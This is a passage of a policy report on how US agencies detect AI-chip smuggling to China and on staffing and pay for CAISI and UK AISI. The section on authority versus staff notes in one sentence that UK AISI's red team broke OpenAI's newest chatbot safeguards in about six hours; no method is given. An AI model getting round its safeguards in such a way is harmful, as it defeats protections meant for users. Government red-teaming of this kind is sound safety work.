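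The calculation assumes a steady queue, in which new applications arrive about as fast as BIS finishes old ones. That was probably untrue in 2025. People familiar with the figures told Bloomberg that BIS finished about 25 per cent fewer applications than in 2024 but received only 15 per cent fewer. BIS finished 30,500 in 2025, which implies about 40,700 in 2024. If it also received about 40,700 in 2024, it received about 34,600 in 2025. The backlog could therefore have grown by about 4,000 in 2025, although the average wait rose by only two days.

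The average may not reflect such growth because BIS calculates it from finished applications. Suppose officials set aside 1,000 difficult applications for a year and decide everything else as usual. Those applications don't affect the average while they are pending. If BIS then decides them all after 365 days, along with 30,500 others that took 62 days each, the average rises to about 72 days, which makes BIS look slower even though it has cleared its backlog.

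Surveys can include some of these unfinished cases. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reports on a July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade group. Of the 31 respondents, 66 per cent had applications pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent had some pending for one to two years. The sample is as small as CSIS's and open to the same bias, but BIS's average would not include these waits until the cases closed.

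The November 2026 rule on remote access will probably lengthen the queue, because more chip exports now need a licence. Exempt recipients headquartered in America must still report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so BIS will have those reports to read as well.

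## How diverted chips are found and exporters investigated

Licensing officers can only judge what exporters declare, and smugglers lie on the form or never file one. Enforcement staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have to find the smuggled shipments, trace the chips and gather evidence that a court will accept. Most of this is detective work, but it needs engineers for a few tasks, such as telling a working AI server from a fake.

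### Where leads come from

An investigation may start with a tip, an odd payment or a pattern in customs records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found leads in records that outsiders can obtain. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, its analysts found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million as part of larger contracts. They also used trade data to find 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China.

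This work needs people who read Chinese and understand customs data. They also need some knowledge of the products, because a contract may give only a server's model number. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so it probably missed many others.

Investigators then find out who is behind the buyer. Hao Global, a Texas company, had been inactive for ten years when it began buying AI chips in October 2024, using a vacant office suite and a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, reports that the company and its owner received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. A fraud investigator could spot these signs without knowing what the chips do.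 The owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

In a related case, an undercover agent watched workers at a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. The surveillance was police work, but someone who knew the hardware had to confirm what the relabeled equipment was.

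### What happens in an end-use check

Two groups of BIS staff check goods that have already shipped, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Export compliance specialists use shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to identify risky shipments. Export control officers then visit the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used properly.

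The specialist rates the result favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate. After an unfavourable or unverified result, the specialist should put the company on a watch list or refer the case to investigators. A failed check can also limit the American exporter's ability to ship, according to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*.

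The officers are special agents whom BIS posts to embassies and consulates. An agent with a checklist can compare the serial numbers on a data centre's servers with the export records. An engineer would also have the operator switch on the servers, and would then read each chip's identity electronically. The engineer could compare the inventory with the site's electricity supply too. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a site with 1,000 such servers running at full load should use about 10 megawatts.

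Usage logs record which jobs ran on the chips, when, and under whose account. They can help investigators find out whether a Chinese company is using the site remotely. But it takes an engineer to tell a real training run from trivial jobs run to make the chips look busy, and an accountant or linguist may then have to identify the customer behind an account.

Even counting chips can be difficult. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Inspectors checking such an inventory need to know that an ordinary AI server holds eight chips, while one of Nvidia's large racks holds 72. The roughly 50,000 missing chips might have been in storage or in transit, so the gap was a good reason to investigate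 but did not prove smuggling.

### Checks and officers abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers carried out about 88 per cent. The report does not give the number of officers, but BIS's undated web page *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven posts and an analyst in Ottawa.

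| Post | Officers | Countries and territories in the office's trade guides |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | China, South Korea |
| Frankfurt | 2 | European Union, Switzerland |
| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Singapore | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| New Delhi | 1 | India, Pakistan |
| Dubai | 1 | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
| Istanbul | 1 | Turkey |
| Helsinki | 1 | None listed |
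| Taipei | 1 | None listed |

The guides explain local trade rules to exporters, and an officer's actual territory may be wider. With eleven officers, each would have made about 147 checks in the year, or nearly three a week, on all kinds of goods. The number of officers is uncertain. Kessler (2026), who runs BIS, told Congress in July in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas, a figure that may include newer posts or other staff.

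The Singapore office has a particularly large task. Malaysia alone imported about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch data cited in Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*.

BIS approved 642 checks in China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, about one for every 14,600 exports. Random checks at that rate would catch very little, so the programme depends on the specialists who choose which shipments to check.

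The inspector general found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Specialists had failed to put companies on the watch list after 13 bad results, and had failed to open investigations after five. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the case software sends no reminders and supervisors had to look up each check individually. A capable general manager with a spreadsheet could have prevented this without a chip engineer's help.

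### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to smuggle servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and director of the server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a broker. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which has since cut ties with all three.

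According to The Vanguard's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Smugglers repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

Prosecutors also say the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many servers. An engineer could have suspected this from the orders alone. Epoch estimates that the orders contained about 80,000 chips, enough for 10,000 eight-chip servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of power. A generalist would have seen that the orders were very large but might not have asked whether the buyer had enough power to run the servers.

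Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers that did not work. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could be moved. Sun also lied to the inspecting officer, according to the indictment. An inspector who checked only the stickers could have found every serial number in place, but switching on a few servers would have exposed the fraud.

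Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November 2026, while Chang remained a fugitive.

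BIS was one of the two lead agencies in the investigation. A former law-enforcement official told CBS News that the case began at BIS and that investigators brought in the FBI because they were "really stopped up" (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). CBS's sources say Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Kessler obstructed dozens of investigations involving Nvidia chips. Lutnick's spokesman calls any claim of interference by him "completely false". If the sources are right, better technical staff would not have moved those cases forward.

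### Penalties and the Entity List

BIS can fine companies on its own, but it has to refer criminal cases to the Justice Department. In fiscal 2025 its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions, and it completed 53 administrative cases. Many of the convictions had nothing to do with chips, such as those for smuggling guns to Mexico or aircraft parts to Venezuela.

Total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which BIS presents as proof of tougher enforcement. Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). But $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties came from one company, Cadence, which had exported chip-design tools to buyers on the Entity List. Fines that depend on a few large cases are a weak basis for paying permanent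 staff.

Fines and prison sentences do little against a foreign company that keeps its people and money out of American reach. But BIS can largely cut such a company off from controlled American goods, without a trial, by putting it on the Entity List. To list a company, a committee from several departments needs only a reasonable belief that it is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

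The owners of a listed company can set up a new one under a different name, so officials have to keep updating the list. That takes people who can read foreign company registers and follow chains of ownership. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to some affiliates of listed companies, which would have made this evasion harder, but in November it suspended the rule for a year.

The Megaspeed case shows how long a listing can take. The Commerce Department says that its investigation began in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. BIS added Megaspeed to the list on 23 November 2026, after making no additions for more than a year. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US trade representative's office had all supported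 the listing. It also cites a trade expert who thinks the wording may still let Megaspeed obtain many types of AI chip. Lawyers drafting entries need advice from someone who knows the products to avoid such gaps.

### How many investigators, and how many engineers

BIS had 299 enforcement positions by July 2026, up from 247 in 2024 and 171 in 2013. Fewer than 200 of its staff are special agents. RedState, citing The Atlantic, reports that three or four of these agents at a time were guarding Lutnick. The Commerce Department acknowledged temporarily assigning agents to his security detail, citing threats against him. In July, Kessler told Congress that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

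For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for 669 enforcement positions, more than twice the current number. It also requested 38 specialised engineers and technical experts for the licensing side of BIS. They would determine whether goods needed a licence and testify in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

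BIS is therefore asking for about one engineer for every ten new enforcement staff. That ratio seems sensible for work that is mostly interviews, records and surveillance. But many cases could take longer without those engineers, because prosecutors have to prove that a particular chip needed a licence, and an agent may not be able to defend the calculation behind that claim under cross-examination.

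### Estimating how many chips reached China

Epoch, a research organisation, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power. Because one newer chip can do the work of several H100s, Epoch's estimate of the number of physical chips is lower, at about 211,000 to 1.09 million over 2024 and 2025.

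Epoch estimated the total by first adding up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had left the legal supply chain, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that figure down for claims that may be false or chips that never arrived, and up for undetected smuggling. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, so the estimate depends heavily on what happened in them.

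The detection rate matters even more. Suppose 130,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China. The total smuggled would be 1.3 million if investigators and journalists had found 10 per cent of it, 520,000 if they had found 25 per cent, and about 160,000 if they had found 80 per cent. Epoch considers detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, which is the main reason its estimate is so wide.

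In its second approach, Epoch multiplied the number of vendors inside China by the chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips each. The sales figures come partly from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), whose researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Vendors may exaggerate their stock or list the same chips twice.

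| Epoch's approach | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving the supply chain | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and averaged the results of the two approaches. Averaging narrows the combined range, so its lower end is above the lower end of either separate range. The combined range may be somewhat too narrow, since a few cases appear in both sets of evidence. The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

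BIS could use such an estimate to judge whether enforcement is working, but would need a statistician to keep the estimate current. The number of seizures alone is a poor guide, because it rises both when smuggling grows and when agents get better at catching it.

### Traces of banned chips in Chinese models

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published evidence that Chinese developers had used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. The group examined six open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had tested in May.

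Before training, a developer fills a model's weights with random numbers. A computer generates these by a fixed procedure from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed and setup produce the same numbers. The chip divides this job among its processing units, each of which runs up to 2,048 parallel streams of work called threads. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 units, so they can run up to 270,336 threads, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 units and can run up to 303,104 or 311,296. The number of threads affects which random number goes into which weight, and traces of that arrangement survive training.

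The researchers recreated the starting numbers for different chips and looked for matches in the published weights. The match disappeared when they changed the number of units or threads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. They also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 per cent, but the researchers also reproduced the patterns of two of the Chinese models on real Blackwell chips.

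The method identifies only the chips that set the starting numbers, and a developer could have done the training, which takes much longer, on other chips. It also cannot locate the chips. Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwell chips abroad lawfully before the remote-access rule of November 2026, so the study does not prove that anyone broke the law, as its authors acknowledge. They also have little confidence in their estimate that five training runs used about 12,000 chips.

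The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reported no comment from the four companies. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had already accused Moonshot in July of obtaining servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand.

BIS should treat such a match as a lead, because investigators would still need shipping records or rental contracts to show how the developer got the chips. Repeating the analysis takes a machine-learning engineer. The method may stop working now that it is public, because a developer can create the starting numbers on a different chip or keep the weights private.

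### Checking a chip's location remotely

Officers could avoid many visits if they could check remotely roughly where a chip was. In the usual proposal, a trusted computer sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre and must go both ways, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds can be at most 100 × *t* kilometres away.

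Suppose a company says its chips are in southern Malaysia, and the trusted computer is in Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts a chip within 500 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network also causes delays, but nobody can fake a nearby location by making the signal travel faster.

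The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have responded to such a message, regardless of the stickers on them. But the method cannot identify who is using a chip remotely, and it fails if someone extracts the secret key. Chips already sold may also lack the necessary hardware or software.

American law does not appear to generally require location checks on exported chips. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring them, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require them. Roll Call reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026, but a committee vote does not bind exporters. In September, C4ADS was still calling for "meaningful post-sale end-user verification".

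Even with a legal requirement, BIS would have a good deal of work to do. Security engineers would have to test the system for ways to cheat it and decide how slow a response must be to cause concern. Agents would have to investigate chips that stopped responding, which might be smuggled, broken or switched off. If BIS monitored a million chips and 1 per cent stopped responding in a year for innocent reasons, it would have 10,000 alerts to investigate, more than five times the number of end-use checks it completed in fiscal 2025.

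## How many specialists the work needs and why they are hard to hire

BIS has asked Congress for 38 engineers and technical experts alongside several hundred new enforcement staff. A body that tests AI models needs a much higher proportion of specialists, because most steps in an evaluation depend on them. In May 2026 IFP estimated the cost of such a body in the United States, which gives a rough idea of how many people it would need.

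### How many people CAISI would need

IFP priced two versions of CAISI. A limited version, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but would have little time to work with companies or foreign partners. An equipped version, at $84 million, could do all the work the AI Action Plan assigns it. IFP consulted members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at similar bodies, including UK AISI.

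IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. This is a salary of $195,200, the ordinary federal maximum in 2025, multiplied by 1.8 to cover NIST's other running costs. Dividing the cost of each work area by $350,000 gives an approximate headcount for the equipped version.

| Work area | Annual cost | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
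| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | About 150 |

IFP budgets separately for computing, contracts and overhead, so these sums should be almost entirely staff costs. The 29 people in the last work area would deal with companies, other agencies and foreign standards bodies, and a good policy official could do much of that. Most of the other 120 would have to be specialists.

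The remaining $32 million pays for managers, support staff and everything else. IFP adds 10 per cent to staff costs for overhead, then 10 per cent of the result for contracts and 8 per cent for computing. The total is 1.1 × 1.18, or about 1.3, times the staff costs. Working backwards from $84 million gives about 185 people, including 35 managers and support staff. But IFP also assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, which would mean only 15 to 25. A fair estimate is 165 to 185 people in total.

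The same method gives a rough staff size for the other budgets under discussion in Washington.

| Annual budget | What it is | Approximate total staff |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | CAISI's current funding | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited version | 57 |
| $27 million | Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped version | 185 |
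| $100 million | Estimate by Jay Obernolte, the House bill's sponsor | 220 |

Transformer's comparison with UK AISI also implied that CAISI had about thirty people, so it seems to employ roughly as many as it can afford. If Congress gave CAISI much more money, hiring would become a harder problem than funding. According to FedScoop, Obernolte proposed an amendment raising his bill's figure to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

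### Why building tests takes more people than running them

IFP assigns nearly twice as many people to developing tests and standards as to running tests and monitoring the field. Once a test exists, running it on a new model takes fairly little extra work. But each new test needs its own tasks and environment, and little of an expert's work on a hacking test carries over to a biology test.

IFP expects most of this effort to come early, because it assumes that finished tests last for many years. Some tests lose their value much sooner because models' scores on them rise quickly. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers) reports that OpenAI's best score on a leading test of PhD-level questions rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to 77 per cent in 2024 and 85 per cent in 2025.

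If a set of tests takes W person-years to build and lasts L years, W/L people have to work permanently on replacements. For example, if 70 people build the first set in two years, it takes 140 person-years. Keeping the tests up to date would then take 14 people if they last ten years, but all 70 if they last two. Replacements should take somewhat less work than the first set because engineers can reuse the software that runs tasks and records results, but CAISI probably still couldn't move most of its test builders to other work.

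IFP's figure of 70 may also be too low. IFP assumes that other agencies will help build the chemical, biological and nuclear tests, and that outsiders will do much of the research on detecting back doors. It also sets aside few people for general capability tests, because companies already do those well.

### What governments and AI companies pay

Most American civil servants are paid on the General Schedule, which is capped at $197,200 in 2026 (NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*). NIST has its own pay system, but its *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered CAISI recruits no more than that. The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer*. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* took OpenAI's base salaries from the forms that American employers file when they hire foreign workers.

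| Post | Annual salary |
|---|---|
| CAISI technical staff, 2026 | $121,785 to $197,200 |
| UK AISI technical staff, 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) |
| OpenAI research engineers, 2025 | $210,000 to $460,000, plus shares |
| OpenAI research scientists, 2025 | $245,000 to $685,000, plus shares |
| OpenAI hardware engineers, 2025 | $250,000 to $555,000, plus shares |

In 2025 NIST advertised a salary of $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist at CAISI, in *Apply on USAJobs*. The lowest-paid research engineer in OpenAI's filings had a salary above the advert's maximum. In 2024 Anthropic offered $140,000 to $190,000 plus shares for an administrator to manage calendars and expense claims, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

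Shares widen the gap further. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 staff in one quarter of 2026, or about $322,000 each. Nearly two-thirds of that was shares. Without them, the cost is about $460,000 per person per year, including bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. These are averages, and a few huge awards may raise them well above what a typical engineer receives. The Federation of American Scientists gives a better idea of individual pay, reporting that AI companies often pay people fresh from a PhD twice the usual federal maximum, and senior researchers at least five times as much.

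UK AISI faces the same competition in London. OpenAI's 110 staff there received £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares in 2025, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. That is an average salary of about £790,000 excluding shares, more than five times UK AISI's maximum.

Britain's top pay rate is worth almost the same as the American one, yet UK AISI has over three times as many staff as CAISI. The federal pay ceiling therefore can't be the main reason CAISI is small.

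### Ways to pay specialists more

UK AISI pays specialists up to £145,000 by adding a technical allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so the allowance nearly doubles the specialist's pay without changing the scale for other officials. The institute's pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of the base salary alone.

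American agencies also have several exceptions. IFP suggests using special scientific and senior-level posts for team leaders, which pay up to $228,000 according to *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* from the federal personnel office (OPM). Agencies can also pay bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with OPM's approval, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. But salary and bonuses together usually cannot exceed the top rate for senior political appointees, which is $253,100 in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. Under that limit, an engineer on $197,200 who was offered a 50 per cent bonus could receive only $55,900 of the $98,600.

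OPM can lift that limit for individual jobs through "critical position pay". The America First Policy Institute also proposes copying a Pentagon scheme that lets officials hire a limited number of experts outside the normal recruitment and pay rules. Its version would allow up to 20 AI experts at a time, which would cover most of CAISI's present staff but only a small part of the staff an equipped CAISI would need.

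Paying 150 technical staff $500,000 each instead of $197,200 would add about $45 million a year before benefits. That is more than half of IFP's budget for an equipped CAISI, and the higher salaries still would not match what AI companies offer in shares. Governments therefore have to rely on people who will accept a large pay cut, at least for a while.

### Tours of duty

Many of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, and some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express. The institute offers them access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish and direct contact with the prime minister's office. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is a 25-year-old American who joined from Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco.

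White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that he wanted CAISI to recruit people for tours of duty too. A wider programme, the US Tech Force, plans to place 1,000 technical fellows in federal agencies for one or two years, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month. This suggests many people would consider government work, though expressing interest did not commit them to applying, and probably few of them are experienced AI researchers.

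When technical staff serve short tours, an agency has to recruit constantly. If 150 technical staff stay for two years on average, the agency has to hire 75 people a year to stay the same size. If they stay for four years, it has to hire about 38.

### Company shares and conflicts of interest

A tester who owns shares in Anthropic could gain or lose a lot of money from an official finding about the company's latest model. American ethics rules can therefore require recruits to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, sold an early stake in Anthropic after he joined, a decision he called "expensive".

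Recruits also lose shares they have not yet earned. Most of Anthropic's newer share awards require four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. For example, an engineer with a $4 million award earned evenly over four years would lose $2 million by leaving after two, or about ten years' pay at CAISI's highest rate.

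Anthropic's stock-market listing, planned for November 2026 at $83 a share, could make hiring harder in some ways and easier in others. Option holders had $119 billion of paper gains at the end of September, so anyone who leaves early may give up a lot of money. But staff can sell listed shares far more easily than private ones, and people who have already made their money can afford to take a government salary. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could each hold at least $1 million in shares they had already earned. An agency that needs 120 specialists might find some among them, but it would have to keep these recruits out of decisions about Anthropic until they had sold their shares.

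Ethics rules also restrict what "senior employees" may do after they leave government. FEDweek reports that one such restriction starts at a basic salary of $197,200 in 2026, so the special posts that pay up to $228,000 have a drawback for an engineer who plans to return to industry after two years.

### Clearances, citizenship and job security

NIST accepts only American citizens for CAISI's research scientist post. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality, including Americans, and sponsor their visas for technical roles, where the skills are hardest to find. Its non-technical recruits have to meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules.

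Security clearance requirements further reduce the number of candidates. For a post assessing how well AI models can hack, NIST would consider only applicants who already held a top-secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence. They also needed a computer science degree, or a degree with a set amount of mathematics, statistics and computing, and at least a year's experience of work such as finding software flaws or writing exploits. These rules excluded self-taught hackers at AI companies, however skilled. Most people who meet all three conditions probably already work for the government or its contractors, so CAISI would often be hiring them from another security agency.

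The clearance requirement is justified because the job involves classified intelligence. But NIST did not list it for CAISI's more general technical post, which shows that an agency can limit the requirement to the people who need it. UK AISI also sets vetting requirements role by role. Its middle levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten, so a newly arrived foreign researcher can do much but not all of the institute's work.

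Ordinary federal hiring rules slow recruitment by requiring officials to rank applicants in a fixed way. For CAISI, NIST uses "direct-hire authority", a legal exception for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, which lets it choose any qualified applicant without ranking them all. Background checks still take time, and the exception does not attract more applicants.

People who get the job may not feel secure in it. New staff may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the government dismisses them unless it certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. An excellent engineer could lose the post because an official forgot to certify them or because the agency's priorities had changed. The removal of the AI researcher Collin Burns from CAISI may have made other candidates more cautious. A company can offset the risk with a large signing bonus for someone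 who gives up valuable shares, but a federal agency mostly cannot.

### Which skills are scarce everywhere

AI companies and governments both want people who can get the best performance out of a frontier model and work out why an agent failed. In 2025 Meta offered some senior researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and OpenAI paid one-off bonuses to keep its own, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. OpenAI also advertised for a head of preparedness to deal with the risks of its models, at $555,000 plus shares. Training more AI engineers inside government helps only for a time, because it makes them more valuable to the companies.

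Chip engineers can also earn a great deal, but BIS needs people who can read a specification, calculate total processing performance and explain the answer to a lawyer or a jury, not people who can design the next AI chip. Many experienced engineers could do the first two, but few know export law, because chip companies usually leave that to their legal departments. BIS can largely solve this problem itself by hiring competent engineers and teaching them the rules, or by pairing each one with an export lawyer.

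Government still has to find the engineers. In December 2025, NIST's *Physical Scientist Job in Washington, DC* (2025) advertised a temporary post in the Commerce Department's chip programme at $167,603 to $195,200, again under the exception for severe shortages. Higher pay and permanent contracts would probably help more with hiring engineers than with hiring AI researchers, because fewer engineers have million-dollar offers.

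The government is partly responsible for the shortage of hackers and biologists with security clearances. Many people have the scientific skills, but only the government can clear them. It could start vetting promising candidates before a post falls vacant, so that the agency would not have to choose between an applicant with a clearance and a better applicant without one.

### Do these bodies need more authority or more staff?

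City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argues that CAISI has the right focus and mainly lacks capacity. Others think legal power and access matter more. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary agreements to become inadequate as companies lose more by being open, and they want the White House to prepare a plan for mandatory testing. If developers stop sharing their models, a larger staff will have less to test. Egan and colleagues also want more money for CAISI, so they do not see legal power as a substitute for staff.

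Britain's experience partly supports the case for hiring specialists. UK AISI has no regulatory power, but in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Davies says companies use such results to strengthen their systems, which gives them a reason to cooperate with good testers.

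CAISI has about a third as many staff as UK AISI and has agreements with five developers, so a body does not need a hundred specialists to get access. UK AISI's size also did not prevent the reported interruption to its access in September. UK AISI's researchers do not learn how developers train their leading models, and hiring more researchers would not change that, because it would require the companies' consent or a law.

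CAISI's published total of models tested is similar to UK AISI's, although CAISI's team is much smaller. But this count leaves out other work, such as UK AISI's long investigation of the July incident, so it does not settle the argument either.

The European AI Office has the legal power that Britain lacks, but without engineers on staff or under contract, it would have to rely largely on the companies' documents.

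More staff would help soonest where a government already has access to a model. CAISI can test open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro as thoroughly as its staff, computing power and time allow. More engineers would also help BIS use its existing authority. Specialists at either agency have much less influence over decisions that political appointees make, such as the June restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

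## What stopped and what continued when US bodies lost staff

BIS and CAISI have both lost experienced people since January 2025, and some of their work has slowed or stopped. Political appointees also held up licences, kept companies off the Entity List and shelved rules during trade talks with China. Critics often blame the delays and stoppages on the staff losses, but more engineers would not have changed those political decisions, so hiring would fix only the failures that come from missing expertise.

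### Losses at BIS

Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) found that BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19 per cent. This is the best count, and it comes from an April investigation, republished by TTNews, that used data from OPM, the federal personnel office. GAO's earlier audit of export controls supports the figure, since its numbers imply that BIS had 533 employees at the end of fiscal 2024, and losing 101 would leave about 432.

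The reporters also looked at Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes rules and reviews licences. They started from the 218 employees in a March 2024 budget request, then used LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews to identify who had left. This method can miss people without public profiles, and it counts departures without subtracting replacements.

GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), published in June, gives figures for the Commerce Department as a whole but not for BIS or NIST, because it reports separately only on agencies with more than 10,000 employees.

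| Group | Period | Loss | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | 2024 to early 2026 | 101 (19%) | Net fall in staff |
| Export Administration, within BIS | March 2024 to early 2026 | Nearly a fifth of 218 | People who left |
| Supply-chain office, within BIS | January 2025 to early 2026 | About half of 85 | People who left, according to one anonymous source |
| Commerce Department | 2025 | 6,720 (14%) | Net fall in staff |
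| Commerce Department | 2025 | 9,521 (21%) | People who left |

Senator Warren's July letter from the Senate Banking Committee says the department lost roughly 20 per cent of its staff. That figure counts only departures; because the department also hired, it shrank by 14 per cent. BIS therefore shrank somewhat faster than the department, but its loss was not unusual for the government. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that most major agencies shrank by more than 10 per cent in 2025, and several by more than 30.

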